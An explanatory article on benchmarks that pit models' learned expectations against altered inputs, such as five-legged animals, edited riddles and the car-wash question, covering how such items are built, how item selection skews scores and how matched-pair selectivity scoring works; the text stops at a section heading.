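# Benchmarks that contradict a model's expectations, and what they show about ordinary use

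## What it means to test a model against its own expectations

In most evaluations of AI models, general knowledge suggests the right answer. Some researchers instead change one detail of a familiar subject and ask about that detail, so that general knowledge suggests the wrong answer. For example, they might show a model a picture of a dog with five legs and ask how many legs the dog has. Riddles can be altered in the same way. In a well-known one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

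Models often do far better on the familiar version of a test item than on an altered one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, scored 100% on unmodified pictures and 17.05% on edited ones. In *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), nine language models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered ones. Newer models show the same gap. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed a subject with its usual number of parts and then with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority verdict of 25 people on each picture. Anthropic's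 Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but got fewer than half of the edited ones right.

So each model has two scores, and it is not obvious which one describes it. Averaging them does not help much, because the average depends on how many altered items the testers included. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports 93.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 45.9% on altered ones for a task about the direction of an object. The overall figure is 77.5% because the test has 160 ordinary pictures and 80 altered ones. If one picture in a hundred were altered, the same two scores would average 92.8%.

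### The terms

A model's *prior* is what its training leads it to treat as likely before it processes the input. The *expected answer* is the answer that is most likely under the prior, such as "four" for the number of legs on a dog. A *conflict item* is a test item whose correct answer differs from the expected answer, and a *control item* is the matching item for which the expected answer is correct. For example, asking how many legs are on a five-legged dog is a conflict item, and asking the same question about the same dog with four legs is its control.

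These definitions depend on what a given model has learned. If a model has never learned how many stripes a certain logo has, it has no expected answer, and counting the stripes on a version with an extra one is an ordinary counting task.

The *conflict rate* is the share of inputs in a given use for which the expected answer is wrong. It is a property of the use, not of the model. The testers set it at one third in the object-direction test just described, and *CounterCount* set it at one half. When the task is counting dogs' legs in family photographs, it must be very low.

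### Three things that conflict items are not

Conflict items can be easy, and errors on them cluster on one answer that the tester can name in advance. When models multiply two long numbers, which is hard, their errors scatter because no particular wrong product looks right beforehand. Picture-counting tasks can blur this difference because models also miscount when there are many things to count, so Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of their counts small. On the edited pictures, the models they tested gave the expected count 39.1% of the time and all other wrong counts combined only 11.4% of the time, a pattern that poor counting alone would not produce.

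Irrelevant details cause a different kind of error. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added unnecessary numbers to simple counting questions. In one question, the reader has a board game and a video game, there is a 13% probability that they come from abroad, a friend thinks the total is probably even, and the model must say how many games there are. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 when it replied at once, but after reasoning at length in writing, it multiplied 2 by 13 and answered 26. The model used a number it should have ignored, since nothing in general knowledge makes 26 a likely number of games. A tester can distinguish this error from the one with the five-legged dog by checking whether the correct answer changes when the detail is deleted, as it does for the dog's fifth leg but not for the 13%.

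Some items fall in between. Gema and colleagues also framed the same trivial questions as famous paradoxes, which makes them similar to the altered riddle. On these questions, OpenAI's o3 scored higher when the prompt contained more distractors. The researchers hypothesize that the distractors hid the famous framing, so the model went back to answering the easy question.

Attacks with meaningless noise are even less like conflict items. The attacker searches for a faint pattern of pixels or a string of junk characters that happens to change a model's output, and a person looking at the input sees nothing important. In a conflict item, anyone can see what has changed and explain why it matters.

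### How a prior can outweigh evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a compact account of what happens on a conflict item. For two rival answers it reads:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how much more probable one answer is than the other before anyone looks at the picture. The likelihood ratio measures how much better one answer accounts for what the picture shows. The posterior odds are the odds after looking. Adding the logarithms of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio is the same as multiplying the two.

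Suppose one dog in a thousand has five legs, which overstates the real rate, and the rest have four. Before a model sees a picture of a dog, the odds are then 999 to 1 that the dog has four legs. Suppose also that the visual signal the model takes from the picture is 100 times as likely to come from a five-legged dog as from a four-legged one. Dividing 999 by 100 leaves odds of about 10 to 1 for four legs, even though the visual evidence favors five.

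The best answer to a given picture depends on the collection it came from. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 dog pictures show five legs. All 100 give off the "five" signal, and so do 1% of the remaining 99,900, because of bad angles and stray shadows. The signal therefore appears in 1,099 pictures, 999 of which show an ordinary dog. A model that always answers "four" makes 100 mistakes in the whole collection, while a model that answers "five" whenever the signal appears makes 999. On a test made only of five-legged dogs, the first model scores zero and the second scores 100%. If half of the test pictures show five legs, the prior odds are even, and the signal favours "five" by 100 to 1.

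A model's failure on these tests may not be just a sensible response to rare events. The figure of 100 to 1 was an assumption, and a sharp, well-lit picture of a five-legged dog should provide much stronger evidence. At 100,000 to 1, the model would answer "five" and lose almost no accuracy on ordinary dogs. The human scores in *CounterCount* suggest that its pictures are this clear, since people did nearly as well on the edited pictures as on the normal ones, without losing accuracy on the normal ones. A model that scores 97% and 47% on the same pairs is therefore either getting too little information from the picture or giving too much weight to its prior. We can't tell which from the wrong answers alone, because the two terms are added together before the model answers.

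Both terms seem to matter. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the expected count in 64–67% of cases where the edit removed a part and in 22–36% of cases where it added one. The likelihood ratio might explain this difference. One leg can hide another, so a view of three legs is only weak evidence against four, while no ordinary view of a four-legged dog shows five. The researchers give a similar explanation, that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one. Rarity does not obviously explain the difference, since three-legged dogs are much more common than five-legged ones.

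### Why training on text favours probable answers

The Bayesian account explains what a prior does, but not why a language model would rely on one in a task where probability is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, traced this to the training task. Developers train a language model mostly by having it predict the next word in huge amounts of text. In effect, the model learns to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest product of two quantities: how well it accounts for the input, and how probable it is as text on its own.

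For many tasks, the prior (how natural an output is regardless of the input) should not affect the answer. One of their examples is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. A coded message has exactly one correct decoding, and every other candidate has zero probability of fitting the input, however natural it sounds. But a trained model's estimate of what fits is never exact. It gives several candidates some small probability, and the more natural sentences among them have the advantage. The noisier the estimate, the more the prior can influence the answer.

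The experiments support this. When the correct decoding was a likely sentence with one word replaced by an unlikely one, GPT-4 tended to write the likely sentence. For example, it decoded a line saying that people's names "were chanted for security reasons" as saying they "were changed". It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53% of the time when it was not. Its accuracy was below 3% on cipher shifts other than the three most common ones, and it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, once the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Models also counted the words in a list more accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, since round numbers appear more often in text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the same work, gives a case in which GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, an error similar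 to miscounting the legs of a five-legged dog.

McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable answers are harder for language models than probable ones, but not that models cannot produce them. They used plain prompts in most of their experiments and note that more sophisticated prompting can raise accuracy considerably. The preprint states that Bayes' rule describes the problem a model has to solve, but does not claim that the model computes a prior and a likelihood internally.

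The models tested also dated from 2023 and 2024, and some of the effects shrank soon afterwards. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did very well on unusual versions of common tasks, scoring 99.9% on acronyms made from the second letter of each word and 100% on the usual first-letter kind. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

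All of this evidence comes from text, so extending it to pictures is an inference, though a reasonable one. As Vo and colleagues point out, developers build vision-language models on top of language models, so a fact learned from text, such as that chickens have two legs, can carry over to a visual task. Alzahrani and colleagues saw almost no change when they replaced words like "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, so recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough for a model to recall how many parts a parrot usually has.

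### History: earlier tests of the same idea, 2019–2023

Researchers were building conflict items long before the current generation of models. The scores below are only of historical interest, but later tests have kept most of the designs.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, an early and influential test of whether models can tell if one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it uses the same words. Four models of the time were nearly perfect when the sentences shared words and the implication held. When it did not hold, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%. The models had learned to treat shared words as a sign of implication, and their training data help to explain why. The data held 2,158 examples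 that supported this shortcut and 261 that contradicted it, so it gave the right answer in about eight of every nine such cases.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) moved the conflict into a document by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. In one example, the passage was changed so that the United States declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany, and the model was asked whom the United States had fought. Depending on the training data, models gave the original answer in up to 20% or up to 75% of cases, and larger models did so relatively more often than smaller ones. Training on passages altered this way nearly eliminated the behavior. In this test, as in later document tests, the altered answer is correct only if the document is the authority. Someone who really wanted to know about the First World War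 would be better served by "Germany".

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 11 tasks, changing a default rule in each but keeping the reasoning the same. Addition moved from base 10 to base 9, where 27 plus 62 makes 100 instead of 89, and in chess the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. A model might fail such a task only because it had missed the new rule, so each task came with an easier question to check for that, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 and three other models mostly did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

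*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven of 99 entries won prizes, and the organisers attributed the effect in four of these to strong priors. In one, the model has to write a saying that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". In another, π is redefined as 462 and the model has to give its first digit. In a third, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers in every case they sampled. According to the organisers, a model draws on both its training and its prompt, and larger models draw more heavily on their training.

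That trend did not always hold. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that a single worked example in the prompt flattened the decline in Google's PaLM models, or reversed it at the largest sizes. When Gema and colleagues ran three of the strong-prior tasks on reasoning models from 2025, longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which scored lower on the altered sayings with reasoning turned on.

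### What ordinary use means

In nearly all of these tests, the model gets one question with no explanation of why it is being asked, and only the first answer counts. Fascendini and colleagues, for instance, sent each riddle as a separate request with no added context. The testers also decide how many items conflict with the model's expectations.

*Ordinary use* means use by people who have real purposes, give context and can reply. Someone who uploads a picture of a five-legged dog probably has a reason, perhaps to check an AI-generated advertisement for mistakes before it is printed, and may well mention it. If the model says the dog has four legs, they can tell it to look again, but only if they notice the error. Someone who was relying on the model to find the extra leg may not notice it.

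People with a real purpose can also give a model text that contradicts its expectations, because prices, office-holders and software commands change after its training ends. For example, someone who pastes in this month's tariff schedule and asks about a rate that has just gone up has unintentionally written a conflict item.

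## Building items whose expected answer is wrong

People sometimes write conflict items by accident, as with the new tariff schedule. To write one on purpose, testers take something that appears many times in models' training data and change it until the familiar answer is wrong.

### Editing a famous puzzle

*Misguided Attention* (2024), an online collection by a developer known as cpldcpu, has dozens of well-known puzzles with a detail changed. In the usual trolley problem, the reader can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. In the altered version the five people are already dead, so pulling the lever would kill someone and save nobody. Another puzzle is to measure exactly 6 litres with a 6-litre jug and a 12-litre jug, which takes one filling of the smaller jug. A third, to measure 4 litres with the same jugs,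 is impossible because filling and pouring only gives multiples of 6. According to cpldcpu, models often answered both jug questions with the kind of complicated pouring that the classic jug puzzle requires. The developer compares this to the Einstellung effect, in which people may apply a practised routine to a problem that merely looks familiar.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for this kind of editing. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly from blogs and children's puzzle sets, and changed each one so that it needed a different line of solution. Changing a speed from 30 to 60 km/h did not count. Each altered puzzle also had to have only one reasonable answer and look as much like the original as possible. Six moderators checked the results. The benchmark, RoR-Bench, is in Chinese and has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with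 pictures. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. DeepSeek-R1 solved 86.5% of the original text problems and 22.7% of the altered ones.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles for *Phantom Recall*, aiming to keep the reasoning the same while changing the answer, sometimes by changing only the numbers. The benchmark therefore catches somewhat different errors from RoR-Bench, where the original method no longer applies. A model that has learned a puzzle's method, but not its answer, can handle new numbers in *Phantom Recall* and still fail in RoR-Bench. OpenAI's o3 did best on *Phantom Recall*, with 59.7%, and GPT-4o got 29.5%.

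### Leaving out the decisive requirement

Some conflict items describe ordinary situations. For example, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Walking is sensible advice for almost any other errand at that distance, so it is the expected answer. But the car has to be at the car wash, which the person leaves out because everyone knows it. The same question about a bakery 50 metres away would make a good control item.

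In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) show Gemini and DeepSeek recommending walking to the car wash. They call the error *salience bias*: a prominent detail, here the short distance, leads the model to work out the wrong thing and overlook what the task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items in which people want help with the costs and schedule of plans such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, in 8.8%.

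SaliTrap differs from the car-wash question more than its paper's title suggests. The car-wash question has a workable answer, to drive, but SaliTrap items are impossible requests. A model passes only if it explains why the plan can't work and doesn't then plan it anyway. In 44.0% of its responses, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but still helped, which counts as a failure. The average item also contains six irrelevant numbers, and models did worse as the count rose. The score therefore combines at least three kinds of failure: missing the requirement, being distracted by numbers (as with the 13% in the question about games), and helping with a request the model has identified as impossible.

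### Changing the rules or the document

A tester can also keep a familiar task and change a rule, as *Reasoning or Reciting?* did with arithmetic in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. This produces a conflict item only when the old and new rules give different answers. For example, 27 plus 62 is 100 in base 9 and 89 in base 10, so a model's answer shows which base it used. But 12 plus 34 is 46 in both bases, so the answer would not show this.

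For documents, the tester picks a question that a passage answers and replaces the answer in the passage with another of the same kind. Longpre and colleagues, for example, changed Germany to Taiwan. The swap has to be thorough, because if the passage still mentions the Kaiser in Berlin, a careful reader has good reason to suspect a mistake, and "Germany" becomes a defensible answer.

### A worked case: VLMBias

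Edited pictures raise all of these problems and some of their own. VLMBias, which Vo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a good example. It has 1,392 pictures of seven kinds of subject.

For the animals, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species, then had an image model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, draw each one from the side and add a leg. People reviewed the results and kept one clear picture for each of 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Each picture appears at three sizes, which makes 273 images. The human check mattered because image models also have priors. When the researchers asked Gemini for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. They produced the flags, boards and chess positions with code, which can add exactly one star or remove exactly one row.

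The questions do not mention what is normal. For an animal, they are "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." For a Nike shoe, the question refers to stylised curves rather than swooshes, so that it does not reveal the brand.

The researchers then checked that the models knew the subjects. They showed five models 66 unmodified pictures, covering every subject except the patterned grids, and asked two questions about each. All five models got every question right. On the test pictures, the same models averaged 17.05% accuracy across the seven subjects, and 75.70% of their responses matched the expected answer.

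| Subject | What the researchers changed | Pictures | Correct | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, curves, circles or points | 207 | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2% | 93% |
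| Optical illusions | Half unmodified, half with the answer reversed | 396 | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22% | 43% |

The 17.05% average includes items from two of the seven subjects that are not conflict items in the sense used here. Some of the optical illusions are unmodified, so the textbook answer is correct. Models got 78.0% of those right and 23.7% of the modified ones. Without the unmodified illusions, the overall average falls to about 13%. The patterned grids are new designs that no model could have learned about, so the expected answer comes from the neighbouring cells and not from training. They test a related habit, assuming that a pattern continues.

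The illusions also show a limit of the 100% check. All five models passed it by naming the illusion and giving its textbook question and answer. But when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked the question about unmodified illusions, it was right only 42.7% of the time, compared with 65.9% for modified ones. Giving the expected answer about the original picture is therefore stronger evidence of a prior than knowing the textbook answer.

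### What the VLMBias errors consist of

Vo and colleagues ran two experiments that help to separate poor vision from too much trust in the prior.

In one test, they cut animals and logos out of their backgrounds and redrew flags and boards to look much less like the familiar originals. Accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% of responses to about 27%. Models gave the expected answer less often, but about half of the time they replaced it with a different miscount, which shows a weakness in counting that the prior had hidden.

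The other experiment used a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, which has a vision encoder that turns the picture into numbers and a language model that produces the answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The full model, using the same encoder, answered "4" for 99.43% of the pictures. So the encoder's output contained the information, but the language model didn't use it. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the prior outweighs the picture, although the model's language part is tiny by current standards. The classifier also had about 5,600 training pictures, and it might have learned to spot traces of the image editing as well as the extra leg.

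Size did not help the open models in the study. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected, wrong answer 52.6% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version gave it 67.9% of the time. Training for the task mattered more, since Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters but can mark the position of each object it counts, got 74.4% of the animals right.

On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' written reasoning got longer, then declined. The share of expected answers kept falling, so the errors after very long reasoning were increasingly of other kinds. The extra reasoning did not necessarily cause the decline, because the models set its length and may have written most about the pictures that were hardest for them.

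The newest models in the paper are from 2025. Grok-4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%, and nearly all of GPT-5's advantage came from a few subjects. It got 84.7% of the chess pieces right but only 4.8% of the animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar result on PriVE-Bench, another set of edited pictures. GPT-5 got 93.2% of the original counting pictures right but only 15.1% of the edited ones. The closest evidence for models from 2026 is from Alzahrani and colleagues, whose edited pictures Sonnet 5 still got wrong more than half of the time.

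A much higher score on VLMBias in future would need careful interpretation, because developers can train for this test. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that got none of the VLMBias animals right. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, they got 22% to 35% of the VLMBias animals right. Their gains on the other VLMBias subjects were smaller and less consistent, so they had learned something about legs but not a general habit of checking the picture.

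### What a sound item needs

A tester who wants to blame a failure on the prior has to rule out several other explanations.

The model must hold the prior. If it does not, the failure may be ordinary ignorance, or the tester may have guessed wrongly about what the model expects. PriVE-Bench shows how much this varies between subjects. GPT-5 was right about only 60.8% of the original medical pictures, so many of its errors on the edited versions could come from not understanding the pictures. It did better on the edited industrial pictures (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so it does not seem to have expected the answers the testers had in mind.

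If an item depends on an unstated requirement, the model must also know that requirement. Wu, Xue and colleagues tested this on cases where a model had noticed the trap but complied. When they asked again without the surrounding story, all four models tested answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the models knew the requirements, but they had already shown some of that knowledge in their first responses. The check did not cover cases where a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 29% to 60% of responses, depending on the model. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for those cases, though it seems likely that a current model knows slotted spoons leak.

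Each item needs a single correct answer, because otherwise a "failure" may be a reasonable reading that the tester did not anticipate. In one of the variants by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction." The intended probability of a collision is zero, since all the ants go the same way. But nobody can pick randomly from one option, so the sentence looks like a mistake. One model's response explicitly interpreted it as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the answer to the original puzzle, three quarters, as many careful people would.

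In another of their variants, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The solution to the familiar riddle is that the river is frozen, but the intended answer here is that the dog is bald. That answer is also a riddle solution and doesn't follow from the facts, and the researchers later rewrote the question as a choice between the two explanations. Some prompts in *Misguided Attention* have the same weakness. For several altered riddles, cpldcpu lists only a wrong answer, such as "definitely not a candle", so a grader can recognise the expected answer but can't mark any other answer correct.

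To test whether models were silently correcting apparent typing errors, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. Across the text problems, the average gap between scores on the original and altered versions shrank only from 52 points to 47. The instruction made more difference for some models. GPT-4.5 rose from 17.9% to 40.7% on the altered picture problems, while its score on the originals fell from 91.2% to 77.2%. Assumed typing errors therefore explain a small part of the average gap and perhaps a large part for certain models and items. The instruction may also have made models more careful in general, which would make these estimates too high.

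People must be able to see the edit, or the item tests eyesight. Vo and colleagues showed their edited animal pictures to 78 people. Those who had two seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.75% of the pictures, and even those who had a fifth of a second got 50% right. The study didn't test people on the other six subjects, and the car logos are the ones where it is most doubtful that people can see the edit. The badge takes up a small part of a picture of a whole car, and models got 0.4% of the car logos right, compared with 17.6% of the shoe logos, which are larger in the picture. Both the models' prior and the size of the badge could explain that result.

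The wording of a question must not lead the model toward an answer. Some earlier tests paired a picture of a cat smaller than a mouse with a question such as whether the mouse is smaller than the cat. A model that says yes may have ignored the picture, or it may tend to agree with the question. VLMBias avoids this problem in its counting questions but not in a supplementary question about whether a five-legged animal is "an animal with 4 legs". Models answered that question correctly for only 25.11% of the edited pictures, and a tendency to agree could explain some of the errors. Written cues inside the picture matter too. When the researchers printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, average accuracy on the counting questions fell by 4.5 points.

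Cues can also point toward the unusual answer and make a model look better than it is. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) drew four altered subjects with a few lines of code, and Gemini 3 Pro got all four right. But the six-legged cat had "Count carefully!" written in red beneath it. The cat was also a few ovals and sticks, so it may not have made the model strongly expect four legs. Four successes like these are not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would do well on realistic pictures.

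### Keeping only the items that a model fails

Many candidate items are too easy, and testers often discard the ones that a strong model answers correctly. This makes the test harder, but its scores no longer measure how well the model does on items of that type.

Suppose that models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate items correctly, and that 100 of the items they miss are the same. The tester keeps only the 200 items that A missed. A scores 0% on these and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full set. Suppose also that model C answers 700 of the 1,000 correctly, with its errors spread evenly. C did worst on the full set, but it gets about 70% of the selected items right and ranks first because its errors overlap least with A's.

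SaliTrap uses a strong version of this procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 took turns attempting the candidates. A natural-sounding candidate could enter the benchmark if the model attempting it failed. If the model saw through the trap, Claude Opus 4.7, in a separate role as editor, rewrote the item to hide the trap better. The researchers kept up to five candidates per starting idea, using a scoring formula that favoured severe failures. They also ran each candidate five more times and dropped it if the usual result differed from the original. This last step removes failures due to bad luck, but it also means that the model that first failed an item will probably fail it again in the final test.

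All four of these models are among the 12 in the results. If Claude Opus 4.7 had been used to select a quarter of the final items and had failed all of them again, its 54.8% overall would mean about 73% on the remaining items. The true figure is probably lower, since a strong model fails less often and so contributes fewer items. The ranking of models with similar scores is also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1, which was used to select items, scored 23.8%, and Kimi-K2, which was not, scored 23.9%. DeepSeek-R1 might well have scored higher than Kimi-K2 on items chosen without either of them.

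The practice has a reasonable defence. If a model fails one natural item in a hundred, a tester who wants 1,000 failures to study would have to write and check about 100,000 items. Selecting items that models fail takes far less work, and it keeps a test useful as models improve. The failures may also be general. The eight models that had no part in choosing the SaliTrap items scored between 8.8% and 44.5%, and all 12 models failed 207 items, so the traps do not merely exploit quirks of the four used to select them. Someone who wants to find out why models fail, or whether a new training method fixes the problem, needs a concentrated set of failures. Wu, Xue and colleagues state that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

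Testers can also choose the original items by how well models solve them. Yan and colleagues chose puzzles that leading models already solved well, which helps to show that the models know the usual solution. But this choice also keeps scores on the originals high, so it accounts for part of the gap between 86.5% and 22.7%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used model responses in the models' favour. When a model gave a logically valid answer they hadn't intended, they reworded the puzzle instead of counting the answer as a failure.

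## Scoring conflict items in matched pairs

A model can answer a sound conflict item correctly for the wrong reason. If it answers "drive" to the car-wash question, it may have worked out that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may recommend driving whatever the errand. When the company Opper AI asked 53 models the question ten times each, only five said "drive" every time. That result doesn't show whether those five would also recommend driving to a bakery 50 metres away.

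Testers can ask the control question along with the conflict item and score the two answers together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, set out a way to do this for questions with an unstated requirement, and ran three studies with it.

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

The method needs two proportions. The first, pA, is the share of responses to conflict items that give the answer the requirement calls for, such as "drive". The second, pR, is the share of responses to control items that give that same answer, although the requirement no longer applies. So pR is the rate of over-correction, and 1 − pA is the rate of misses. Selectivity is the difference between the two proportions:

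S = pA − pR

A model that always says "drive" has a pA of 1, a pR of 1 and a selectivity of 0. A model that always says "walk" also has a selectivity of 0, and so does one that picks at random. Only a model that is right on every item reaches 1. Balanced accuracy, (1 + S)/2, rescales selectivity (S) so that guessing between two options scores 50%. It equals the average of a model's accuracies on conflict items and control items.

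A little algebra gives the error that comes from scoring conflict items alone:

pA − (1 + S)/2 = [pR − (1 − pA)]/2

Accuracy on conflict items exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the over-correction rate and the miss rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a conflict-item accuracy (pA) of 0.916 and an over-correction rate (pR) of 0.306, which gives a selectivity of 0.610 and a balanced accuracy of 0.805. Its over-correction rate exceeded its miss rate (0.084) by 0.222, and half of that, 0.111, is the gap between its conflict-item accuracy and its balanced accuracy.

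Counted by pairs, GPT-5.4's most frequent answer switched correctly between the two versions in 63 of 100. It gave the "drive" type of answer to both versions in 29 pairs and the "walk" type to both in 8. A test with only conflict items would have credited it with 92 correct answers, because it would have counted those 29 as correct too.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, which suits a test with equal numbers of conflict and control items but not situations where conflicts are rare.

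### Varying the distance

The first of the three studies measured how strongly models prefer one answer, which a simple count of right and wrong answers can't show. Li and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on their own computers so that they could read the probability of each possible next word. After the question they added a marker, "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

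s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The distance ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and trips to a coffee shop. A positive score favours walking.

For the coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be below zero at every distance, because the car has to be there. The two curves had much the same shape in all seven models, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97, but the car-wash curve was lower. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash, so the odds were still about 130 to 1 in favour of walking to the car wash. The errand shifted the models' preferences, but only as one consideration added to the distance, when it should have settled the question.

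Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, the right answer, in all six, apparently because its preference for walking was so weak that a modest shift reversed it. At 10 metres, its score fell by 3.0, from +0.9 for coffee to −2.1 for the car wash. The errand affected Qwen3-4B more, lowering its score by 13.9, from +26.7 to +12.8, but the model still favoured walking.

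The curves also show that selectivity depends on the distance the tester chooses. At 100 metres, Qwen3-32B favours walking on both errands, so it has no selectivity. At 2 km, it favours driving to the car wash and walking to the coffee shop, which would count as a perfect switch.

These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They did better on some other requirements. When the nearby option meant carrying a large purchase home on foot, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. When a cheaper venue could not provide the service, five of six chose correctly at every price.

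One claim from this study has not held up. An earlier version of the paper reported that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. To measure this, the researchers replaced the 100 metres with 100 kilometres, a huge change, and the car wash with buying a coffee. When they used vaguer replacements for both, the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 18.7, and they now treat it only as a rough ranking.

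### HOB: five kinds of unstated requirement

The second study tests whether the problem extends beyond car washes. The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) has 500 prompts that combine a misleading cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement. They include 142 conflict items and 141 control items. Most of the others vary how strong the cue is or how openly the prompt states the requirement. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times.

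On the conflict items, 84.2% of responses were correct on average, but the figure depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| What the cue's answer overlooks | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or a time window | The store is already closed | 81.7% |
| What a place offers | A gas station doesn't repair tires | 83.9% |
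| What the means can do | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A broken precondition | The car has a flat tire | 93.3% |

The car-wash question is an unusually hard example of its kind, and a model's answer to it predicts little about its answers to related questions. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, preferred driving to the car wash in every phrasing but got only 31.7% of HOB's presence items right. In 19 scenarios with three strengths of cue, accuracy fell from 84.3% with the weak cue to 70.0% with the strong one.

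The earlier version of the paper had a more dramatic headline result, that no model exceeded 75% on HOB. In that scoring, a prompt counted as correct only if all ten responses were right, and the score covered all 500 prompts, including the controls. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74.6%, but 90.9% of its responses to the conflict items were correct.

The average on the control items was 73.9%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 80.8% on conflict items but only 51.9% on controls, which suggests that it got many conflict items right by habitually choosing the more laborious option. GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.6% on conflict items and 87.2% on controls, so it more often tended to choose the less laborious option.

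HOB's pairs are too loosely matched to settle this, however. In one conflict item, someone needs a car washed before a road trip. In its control, the person needs to pick up a gift card from the car-wash counter for a friend's birthday, which changes the errand. The two versions of an item differed in length by 10 words on average. In a check of 100 pairs, only 4 met the researchers' later standard for closeness. Some controls also lack a single right answer. In one, a person who wants to move a desk lamp upstairs could either carry it or hire movers.

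### CORE-100: pairs that differ by a few words

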